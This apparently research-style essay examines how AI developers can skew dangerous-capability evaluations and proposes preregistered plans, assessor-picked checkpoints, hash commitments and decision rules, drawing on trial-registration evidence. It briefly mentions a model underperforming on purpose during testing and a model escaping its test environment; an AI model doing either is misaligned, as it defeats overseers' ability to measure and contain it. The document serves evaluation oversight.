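# Limiting developer discretion in dangerous capability testing: registered plans, assessor-chosen checkpoints, verified deployment and pre-set decision rules

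## What choices remain with a developer when the test is standardised?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases itself, to accomplish. This is separate from whether the model behaves as its developer intended, so a model that does can still be dangerous in this sense.

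Developers run many of these tests on their own models before release. A standard could fix the questions, the scoring and the pass mark, but the developer would still choose which version of the model to test, how much effort to put into drawing out its capabilities, and how to interpret an unclear score. Developer latitude means the choices that can still change an assessment's outcome once its method is fixed. Four proposals aim to narrow it. The developer could register its assessment plan before any results exist. An outside assessor could pick the version and the settings. Cryptographic checks could confirm that the released model is the one that was tested, and a pre-set rule could determine how to interpret an ambiguous result.

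### From a score to a release decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing an existing model. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that are safer stand-ins for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to perform them. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk. Developers often leave unstated the assumption that a model probably lacks the dangerous capability if evaluators cannot get it to do well on the proxy tasks. This holds only if the tasks are good proxies and the evaluators tried hard enough.

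A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies whose safety policies appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had set such thresholds. Most of these are descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A test score is evidence about whether a model fits the description, but someone still has to judge whether it does. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

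OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer gets from a test score to a decision. Early in testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. By release, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and its *Safety overview* describes the protections that followed, including stricter isolation of the model inside the company.

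### One standardised test, from training to release

Suppose a standards body publishes a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons, with fixed questions and marking. A model that scores below 50% counts as below the capability threshold, which is called a rule-out, and can be released without extra safeguards. The developer therefore has a reason to want a low score, and it still makes five choices between the end of training and release.

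The developer still chooses which version of the model to hand over for testing. Training produces many saved copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Versions also differ in how they are trained. The one for customers learns to refuse harmful requests, while a helpful-only model learns to answer every request, so that testers can measure capability without refusals. If a standard calls only for a test of "the model", the developer can choose any of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same weights, describes tests on multiple snapshots (checkpoints) and a final judgement based on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The proposed limit is to let an assessor, a person or body outside the developer, choose the checkpoint.

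A rule of "test exactly what you ship" would make the measurement of dangerous capabilities worse unless the helpful-only model went through the test too. Refusals can make a capable model look ignorant, and attackers have ways around them, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for measuring models both before and after safeguards are added. Anthropic found several of its biological tests prone to low scores caused by refusals, so it took some of the published scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. That is a sensible way to measure the capability, although the helpful-only model, which shows it best, is by design not the version customers get.

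Elicitation settings are the prompts, tools, agent software, sampling and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. METR warns that an evaluation may significantly underestimate a model without a dedicated elicitation effort. A standard can require that effort without specifying the settings. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and two honest teams could build quite different test set-ups to meet that requirement.

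OpenAI's policy treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do, and a lower bound is hard to use for ruling out a capability. A score of 48% does not show that nobody could get the model to 50%. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests matching the effort to what realistic attackers could manage and leaving room for techniques that appear after release. Both suggestions require judgement, which the proposal would hand to the assessor who picks the checkpoint. An outside tester can at least record the checkpoint and the level of effort it used. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reported that it ran one set of tests on the more recent of two pre-release checkpoints, with the model's thinking set to "xhigh".

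Someone also has to decide which runs count. A model's answers vary between attempts, so testers often run a task several times. A pass@1 score gives the model one attempt per task. A pass@12 score counts a task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, and consensus@32 takes the most common of 32 answers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found all three in one developer's published tests: pass@12 for hacking exercises, often pass@1 for self-improvement tasks, and consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology. There can be good reasons for the differences, since an attacker may retry a hack many times and need only one success. But if a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task, and attempts are independent, it scores 10% on pass@1 and 72% on pass@12, on opposite sides of the imaginary pass line.

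Runs also fail for technical reasons. If a tool crashes halfway through, the tester must decide whether to count the attempt as a failure or repeat it. A registered assessment plan would settle these choices before anyone has seen a result. In it, the developer files a time-stamped description of the tests, the analysis and the possible conclusions.

The developer may keep changing the model after testing it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, gives results for a "near-final release checkpoint". Small changes may not affect dangerous capabilities, and some developers are looking for automated measurements that would confirm this. The Frontier Model Forum, however, considers these not yet reliable.

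Under the proposed technical limit, the developer publishes a hash commitment before release. This is a short digital fingerprint of the tested weights, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The developer later shows that the machines serving customers run the same weights. It could do this through attestation, a signed statement, usually from the hardware, that identifies the software and model a machine is running. Or it could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else, such as the weights.

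The developer still has to interpret the score. A result of 49% passes, but if the measurement is uncertain by two points either way, it is weak evidence that the model belongs below the line. Real results can be this close. On one long virology task, Anthropic reported a score of 0.81 against a benchmark of 0.80. This made little practical difference because the company was already applying the safeguards for that threshold as a precaution. In a test of harmful manipulation, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold. The company classed the result as inconclusive, saying that the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. OpenAI labelled its unclear early result for Astra "cannot rule out". Both labels may be fair, but they imply different defaults, since "inconclusive" leaves the question open while "cannot rule out"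 treats the threshold as possibly crossed until better evidence arrives.

A decision rule would set the default in advance by assigning a conclusion to every possible result. It might include a guard band, which is a margin between the threshold and the score needed to pass. The size of the margin would depend on the uncertainty of the measurement. With a threshold of 50% and a guard band of three points, the imaginary model would have to score below 47% to pass.

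### How much the choice of version can matter

We can calculate the effect of the first choice, which version to test. Suppose the developer has eight candidate versions of its model, whose scores on the standard test are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 3. The pass line is still "below 50".

A typical version narrowly fails. The pass line is one third of a standard deviation below the mean, so a version chosen at random passes with probability Φ(−1/3) ≈ 0.37, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all eight fail is about 0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025, so the chance that at least one passes is about 97.5%.

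| Versions tested | Chance that at least one passes | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 51.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 49.3 |
| 4 | 84% | 47.9 |
| 8 | 97.5% | 46.7 |

A developer that can choose freely among eight versions is therefore almost certain to pass, and by a fairly comfortable margin, even though its average version fails. If the standard instead required all eight versions to pass, the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,900, with the same questions, marking and pass line. A guard band helps less than one might expect. With the line at 47, a random version passes only 9% of the time, but at least one of eight still passes about 53% of the time.

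Checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, so their scores are probably correlated, which gives a developer less variation to choose from than the assumption of independence implies. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the expected lowest score would be about 48 instead of 46.7, still under the line.

The cause of the scatter also matters. If the eight versions are equally capable and their scores differ only through luck in the testing, the lowest score is on average more than four points too low, and a fresh test of the same version would probably give a score near 51. If the versions really do differ, the lowest scorer may be less dangerous, and the developer can reasonably choose it as long as it releases that version. In practice, both luck and real differences probably contribute. Retesting the chosen version would help to show whether its low score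 was luck, and checking the deployed weights would show whether the developer had released a different version, so neither check can replace the other.

### Deliberate and innocent selection

A developer that tests all eight versions and reports only the lowest score is deliberately selecting its result. The same bias can arise unintentionally. For example, a team tests a candidate a week before launch and gets 52. It tests again because someone notices that the prompt format was slightly off or that a newer checkpoint has just arrived. Once a version passes, the team stops, because the launch is close and nothing looks wrong. With the numbers above, this takes fewer than three tests on average. The team had a reason for each step and may sincerely regard the earlier scores as faulty trials.

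Conditions in the industry make innocent selection plausible. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that, for models near a threshold, one common type of assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the test candidate is received, or longer if something needs a closer look. It recommends giving assessment teams some distance from project pressures, and it lists confirmation bias and "fishing" for particular results among the problems that registration can help prevent. These statements show that developers themselves regard the risk as real, but they don't measure how often innocent selection happens in dangerous capability testing.

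Developers can select favourable results without meaning to, because they tend to check worrying results more closely than reassuring ones. If a score of 52 threatens the launch, people look for bugs in the test and often find one, since complicated tests usually have some. The same bug can go unnoticed if the score is 48 and nobody is worried. The Forum advises that surprisingly low results may also deserve further testing, because they can point to a broken set-up or a model that is underperforming on purpose, but a team short of time has little reason to investigate them.

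Which remedies can work depends on the kind of selection. Penalties for false reporting may deter a developer that hides seven results, but they do little about a team that believes its own explanations. A plan registered in advance, or a checkpoint that someone else has picked, removes some of the choices whatever the motive. The incentive to select is also weaker for a developer that has already decided to apply the stricter safeguards, as Anthropic had for known biological weapons, because it gains little from a low score. Discretion does the most damage when the developer wants to rule out a dangerous capability and the model is close to the threshold.

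## What does registering an assessment plan in advance commit a developer to?

A developer that registers an assessment plan has to make its choices before it knows which ones would produce a low score. It may still depart from the plan, but readers can compare the registered version with what it did and ask why. How much this restricts the developer depends mostly on how specific the plan is.

### What the plan has to fix

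A registered plan first states the claim under test, in a form that a result could contradict. Most capability thresholds are descriptions, so they need to be made more specific. For example, one of OpenAI's conditions for its "Critical" cyber threshold is that a model can devise and carry out novel attacks "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". Before testing, the developer would have to decide which targets count as hardened, how many the model must break into, and how much help a tester may give. If it decides afterwards, it can dismiss almost any success by saying that the target was too weakly defended or the tester helped too much.

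The plan also needs a list of test items or a rule for drawing them. A developer that uses 100 questions from a bank of 500 could pick unusually hard ones and get a lower score. Instead, it could commit to a random draw and, after lodging the plan, take the seed (the number that determines the draw) from a public source of randomness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, under which developers disclose how they chose any subset of questions. Much of what developers would disclose under this standard after testing could go into a plan beforehand.

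The final checkpoint may not exist yet when the developer writes the plan. The developer can still commit to a rule, such as testing the last checkpoint saved before a certain date, together with the helpful-only model trained from it.

Elicitation is harder to specify in advance, because testers find out which prompts and tools suit a model by trying them. The developer can still commit to a minimum effort and a rule for stopping. It might promise to spend at least 200 hours, then continue until five changes in a row have failed to raise the score by more than a point. The minimum matters more than any maximum, since a developer hoping for a low score has a reason to stop early.

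Testers should also keep the questions they practise on separate from those used for the reported score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance that government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed in 2026, suggests splitting the items three ways. Testers study two to five items closely to see how the model behaves. As a rule of thumb, they then adjust their prompts and settings on another 70–80% and keep the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. If the plan lists the items in each set, testers can adjust their methods freely without seeing how each adjustment affects the final result.

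Fixing the number of runs prevents a team from stopping at the first reassuring one. Suppose a model's true score is 51, it must score below 50 to pass, and each run's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of four runs falls below 50 about 25% of the time. If the developer may report the lowest of the four instead, the model passes about 84% of the time. The plan therefore has to specify both the number of runs and how to combine their scores.

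Rules for excluding test attempts need more care than in most research, because counting a crash or refusal as a failure makes the model look safer. A cautious plan would have testers repeat crashed attempts and would limit the share of answers that may still be missing at the end. If the missing share exceeded that limit, the developer could not claim to have ruled out the dangerous capability.

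The format and scoring of a test can greatly affect the result. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59% on a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both on its recommended version, where the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after OpenAI's report. But a developer free to choose the format after seeing both sets of scores could have reported whichever it preferred.

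Finally, the plan must list the results that would change the developer's conclusion. Some results are informative in one direction only. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so it leads to more testing.

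### A vague clause and a specific one

Suppose a developer registers this:

> We will test a recent version of the model on a range of biology tasks, using state-of-the-art elicitation. Strong performance will lead to further review.

The developer could comply with this clause whatever the test results were. It could test eight versions and report only the lowest score, since all eight are recent. It could drop the tasks on which the model did best, and the remaining tasks would still be a range. If the model scored 60%, the developer could decide that this was not strong performance, or count a one-hour meeting as a review. Because the time stamp would be genuine and the developer would have kept its word, registration might make a selected result look more trustworthy than it is.

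A clause that binds is longer:

> We will test the last checkpoint saved before 1 March and the helpful-only model trained from it. We will first spend at least 200 hours on elicitation, using a separate practice set. Each model will then answer all 200 questions five times, with the prompts and tools that scored highest on the practice set. We will repeat crashed attempts and average each model's five runs. If either average is 47% or higher, or if more than 2% of answers are missing, we will not conclude that the model is below the threshold.

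With this clause and the test logs, a reader could show that the developer had broken its plan, for example by testing a later checkpoint or by passing a model that scored 48%. The clause doesn't establish whether the questions are a good stand-in for building a weapon, or whether 200 hours was enough. Even a detailed plan can describe a poor test, so someone competent also needs to criticise the plan, preferably before testing begins.

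### Fixing a plan without publishing it

A detailed plan for a biology or hacking test may contain information that would help an attacker. Publishing the questions would also let developers train later models on them, deliberately or not. The developer can deal with both problems by splitting the plan into a public part and a confidential annex. The public part would contain the model version, the number and format of the questions, the number of runs, the scoring and the possible conclusions. The annex would contain the questions, the names of pathogens and any ways to get around safeguards.

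McCaslin and colleagues use a similar division for reports. Developers may leave out sensitive details if they share these with an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute also favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous datasets.

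With a hash commitment, the developer can later prove that it did not change the annex, or the whole plan, after registering it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer saves the finished plan as a file and generates a long random number, for example one of 256 bits.
2. It joins the number to the file and runs the two through a hash function such as SHA-256. The function turns input of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, which fits into 64 characters. If the developer changes a single comma in the plan, it gets a completely different fingerprint.
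3. It sends the fingerprint to a time-stamping service or public log, which records the date in a way that the developer cannot alter.
4. It keeps the plan and the random number secret and runs the tests.
5. Afterwards it opens the commitment by releasing the plan and the number. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that the fingerprint matches.

The developer publishes c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and r ‖ m is the random number r followed by the plan m.

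Cryptographers look for two properties in such a scheme, hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody can work out the plan from the fingerprint. This depends on the random number, because without it outsiders could hash guesses at the plan and look for a match. If they knew everything except which 10 of 30 tasks the developer had chosen, an ordinary computer could hash all of the roughly 30 million possibilities within minutes. Adding an unknown 256-bit number makes this search infeasible.

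Binding means the developer cannot find a different plan with the same fingerprint. Such plans must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. But finding two matching files by trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The time stamp on a registered plan proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that the developer had no results by then. The developer could test the model in private, write a plan around the scores and then register it. An outside assessor can largely prevent this by withholding the test questions until the plan is registered. Drawing the questions at random from a bank helps less, because a developer that already has the whole bank can estimate how well the model will do.

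Alternatively, the developer could lodge the readable plan with a government institute. The institute's staff could send back the clause about "a range of biology tasks" before testing starts, whereas a hash commitment would preserve the vague wording. They could also handle the hazardous annex and might notice a second plan for the same model. But the public would have to trust the institute to keep the plan secret, to have enough qualified staff, and to refuse a quiet replacement from a company whose cooperation it needs. Checking a hash doesn't require trusting an institute. The best arrangement is probably to lodge the text with the institute and publish the hash, so that neither the developer nor the institute can change the plan unnoticed.

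### Why a developer could seal several plans

A developer can make as many hash commitments as it likes. Suppose it writes a separate plan for each of the eight versions in the earlier example, where each version has a 37% chance of passing, and gets a time stamp for each plan's fingerprint. It then runs the tests, opens a plan whose version passed and never mentions the others. At least one version passes about 97.5% of the time, the same as if the developer had registered nothing. The fingerprints look like random characters and need not carry the company's name, so an outsider who sees one opened plan cannot tell how many more exist. Binding does not prevent this, because the developer has not changed any of the plans.

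If a developer registered eight plans and cited only the last in support of a release, a complete, numbered registry would let readers see that there were seven others and ask what happened to them. Each developer's plans would be numbered consecutively, and each entry would show which model and capability threshold the plan concerns. The developer would have to disclose every plan in full by a fixed date, including any it had abandoned, and explain why it had abandoned them. The registry's rules could count any plan the developer refused to disclose as a failed test.

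The registry's operator might also remove an entry. If each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, deleting or editing an old entry breaks the chain, and outsiders who have kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. A new numbered entry could hurt a company commercially by revealing that it is about to test an unannounced model. The registry could withhold the model's name until release but still publish the number immediately.

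A developer could bypass the registry by testing privately without a plan. To discourage this, the registry's rules could allow only registered tests to support a rule-out and require developers to declare any earlier results on the same questions. The rules would also have to identify models by something more durable than their names, or a developer could start a clean sequence by renaming a model. Even then, a developer that had secretly found its lowest-scoring version could register a single, fully specific plan for that version, and the registry would show nothing unusual. The developer couldn't do this if an assessor picked the checkpoint.

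### When the plan has to change

Some plans will prove unworkable because a tool breaks or the answer key contains an error. A deviation log lets the developer fix such problems openly. Each entry would give the date, the original procedure, the new one, the reason for the change, and which results the team had already seen. A change made before the team saw any results cannot have been chosen for its effect on the score. If anyone on the team had seen results, the developer should report the score under both the original and the new procedure.

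The log also makes uneven checking easier to spot. If a team corrects faulty questions only after worrying scores, readers can ask whether it looked as hard for faults after reassuring ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers who are still adjusting their methods keep similar records of what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, along with a list of the settings they discarded.

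Even a small technical change to a test can affect which model scores higher. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support the thinking settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic published both sets of scores and does not consider the differences meaningful, but a reader who saw only one set could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was better.

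Developers already keep partial logs of changes after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated list of changes. In one entry, OpenAI reports revising Astra's scores on a set of health tests because of a misconfiguration. The entry gives the reason but omits the old and new scores, which a deviation log would have to include.

Assessors can add tests that aren't in the registered plan, as long as they label them exploratory, meaning that they designed them after seeing some of the results. Without this option, a fixed plan could get in the way of good testing. For example, if a model unexpectedly finds a way out of its test environment, assessors ought to investigate even if nobody registered a test for it.

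The "unplanned" label should matter more for reassuring findings than for alarming ones. If an unplanned test uncovers a dangerous capability, the developer has good reason to hold off on ruling it out. An unplanned test that makes a bad result look harmless is weaker evidence, because the team may have tried several and kept the most reassuring. A developer that wants to rely on such a test can register a new plan and repeat the test on fresh questions. This approach will cause some false alarms, since a team that runs enough extra tests will eventually get a worrying score by chance, but a false alarm usually leads only to a delay while someone checks.

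Anthropic did much the same with a test in which models design RNA sequences. It found that two new measures distinguished between recent models better than the ones it had been using. It published the new measures but kept its benchmarks on the old ones, for consistency with its earlier reports and with how it had scored human participants.

### What current guidance asks for

STREAM comes closest to calling for registration. Two of its 28 criteria concern what a developer decided in advance. A developer can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all. McCaslin and colleagues refined the criteria with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

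One criterion for individual tests gives a developer partial credit for disclosing whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit on a test that matters to the safety assessment, the developer must give the score ranges that would rule the capability in or out, justify them, and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test.

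The developer also has to describe what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion and, for full credit, disclose whether it registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company that told the British and American institutes in advance that its model would move into a higher risk tier if it met three of five conditions. These included beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and improving novices' performance by 30 percentage points. The company could still change its interpretation later if it acknowledged the change.

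Both criteria are weaker than they may look, because STREAM grades reporting, not the testing itself. If the criteria are read literally, a developer that admitted to setting its score ranges after seeing the results could still get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues clearly want developers to set the ranges beforehand, and some may do so to avoid the embarrassment of admitting otherwise. But a regulator that wanted registration would have to require it separately.

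The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice in its glossary. Under its definition, evaluators would approve the experiments and even draft reports of the results before they start working with the model, but the definition doesn't include a time stamp or outside registry. The guidance also leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it without deciding which score would count as dangerous. France's AI evaluation institute comes closer to addressing this in separate advice summarised by UK AISI, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step.

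Evaluation Cards are a format for bringing together published information about AI tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and included preregistration in the resulting framework. But they did not include commitments made before a run in the cards, and expect evaluators to record these in separate registration systems that the cards link to. They did this because the cards draw automatically on published material, and evaluators have tended not to fill in long forms by hand.

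The cards could still help readers check a plan against what happened, but developers would have to publish more than they do now. Reuel and colleagues applied the format to more than 100,000 published results from AI tests in general. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or a sampling setting. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. If a developer registered its settings precisely but published its score without stating the settings it had used, outsiders could not tell whether it had kept to the plan.

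### Do model reports meet the STREAM criterion?

Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports specified concretely what would have changed its conclusion about chemical and biological risk. OpenAI had internal "indicative thresholds", and Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but neither explained in its report how the results would combine to produce a different conclusion.

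The three companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the result reflects normal practice at the time, not a refusal to follow the standard. All three graders had helped write STREAM. They deliberately chose reports that were more detailed than most, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

Anthropic's more recent system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains much more but still doesn't earn full credit. Anthropic concluded that the model is below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model would cross if it could replace the scarce experts such a project needs. The company used two automated tests for this threshold and set a benchmark of "notable capability" for each. The model passed both benchmarks, beating the 75th percentile of human participants on the RNA design task and also succeeding on a task that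 involves predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble. Anthropic had described both tests as necessary but insufficient indicators, so a low score could have supported its conclusion, but a high score left the question open.

The decision then rested largely on the judgement of experts who had worked with the model. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying, including a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It had already identified those two in the previous model, Claude Mythos 5, and found the other two while testing the new one. The new weaknesses may be real and important, but a company that can add disqualifying weaknesses after seeing the results has wide discretion to reach the conclusion it prefers. A generous grader might give partial credit, reasoning that a model without these weaknesses would have crossed the threshold. The card's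 chemical and biological section does not specify how much improvement would have been enough, or mention whether the criteria were registered.

Part of the problem may originate in the companies' safety frameworks, which sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A developer has little to register if it has not decided what would count as crossing a threshold or who makes the decision.

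Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than follow a rigid rule. They suggest that a developer at least register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, and revise the set as it learns more. Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5.1 without giving up expert judgement. Its experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist, and none gave it a 4. The company could have registered in advance that it would treat the threshold as crossed if two experts gave a 4. It could still have overruled the experts, but it would have had to do so publicly and give its reasons.

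## Did registration curb selective reporting in medicine, psychology and economics?

Medical researchers have registered trials in large numbers since about 2000, and economists and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s. They wanted to prevent selective reporting, which is similar to testing eight versions of a model and reporting one. A drug trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The investigators should name one or two of these in advance as the primary outcomes, by which they will judge the treatment. Outcome switching is reporting different outcomes from the ones named in advance without disclosing the change.

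Under the usual standard of statistical significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any single outcome. With 13 independent outcomes, the chance that it looks beneficial on at least one is about 28%. Real outcomes are usually correlated, so the true figure is lower, but an investigator who can pick the primary outcome after seeing the results is still much more likely to announce a success.

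Whole studies can go unpublished too. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024), 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with only 48% of negative ones. A public registry at least lets outsiders see that the unpublished trials took place.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

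In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, the share of apparent successes might have been close to the earlier 57%. Nobody knows how often the earlier investigators did this, but they specified no primary outcome in 7 of their 30 papers.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate registration from everything else that changed at the same time, and there were no unregistered trials after 2000 to compare with the registered ones. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some other explanations. For example, about the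 same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments were not generally tested against tougher alternatives. But they do not claim that registration caused the fall.

Later trials more often measured outcomes that are harder to change, but this explains little of the fall in trials showing a benefit. The study's tables show that 16 of the earlier trials and only 4 of the later ones judged the treatment by blood pressure, artery width or a similar measure, which is easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

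The timing of the registrations is a bigger problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was entered in a registry before publication, even if the trial was already under way. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, so some investigators may have already had much of their data when they registered, in which case registration would have restricted them very little.

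### What happened when trials departed from their registrations

Registration does little to curb selective reporting unless someone compares the registered outcomes with the published ones. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was public, from the registry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the investigators declared the change in their paper. The same rule appears in CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that listed all five journals as endorsers.

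In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the team found discrepancies that the investigators had not declared. Investigators correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial. For the 87% figure, the team counted a missing minor outcome the same as a missing primary one, and it did not judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusion. In 13 trials (19%), investigators left out at least one primary outcome altogether.

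The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials | Protocol public | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 5 of 5 |
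| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 2 of 2 |

Investigators reported primary outcomes most accurately in the journals where protocols were most often public. Publishing protocols may encourage accuracy, but five journals are too few to tell, and the bottom two rows cover only eight trials. A full protocol may also match the paper better than a brief or outdated registry entry does.

The editors' replies help explain why the discrepancies persisted. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* pointed out that readers could compare the documents themselves, although each comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate registrations were mainly a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The editors of the *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", and argued that investigators often have good reasons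 to change them. They often do, but CONSORT already allows such changes if investigators declare them.

One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes, listed in two registries and a protocol from the same period. This resembles a developer sealing several plans and later opening the most convenient one, except that the trial's plans were all public and the journal still published the paper.

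### Detailed plans and bare registrations

The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic details of a study, but researchers can attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses they will test and how they will test them. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this difference to separate the effect of registration from that of a plan. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 reported preregistered trials, 44 with a plan and 39 without.

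Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking and publication bias. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, which tends to leave too many results just above the significance threshold and too few just below it. They estimated publication bias as how many times more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one.

| Randomised trials in economics | Publication advantage of a significant result |
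|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 times |
| All preregistered | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 times |

Registration alone made no visible difference to publication bias or to the share of borderline results that fell just on the significant side of the usual 5% threshold. Trials registered with a plan had less publication bias, and their share of such results was about 10 percentage points lower than in trials registered without one.

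The benefit of plans is less certain than it appears from these figures. Brodeur and colleagues did not include this comparison in their own registered plan and label it exploratory. They found no difference in borderline results at the looser 10% significance threshold. Even at the 5% threshold, trials with a plan did not differ significantly from trials without preregistration. The gap may therefore exist partly because trials registered without a plan were unusually poor. Some researchers may have registered mainly to look credible.

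About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes the researchers had not registered. Results matched the registration slightly more often when it was vague (74%) than when it was specific (68%), probably because many measures fit an entry like "health outcomes". A checker who only counted matches would therefore favour vague plans.

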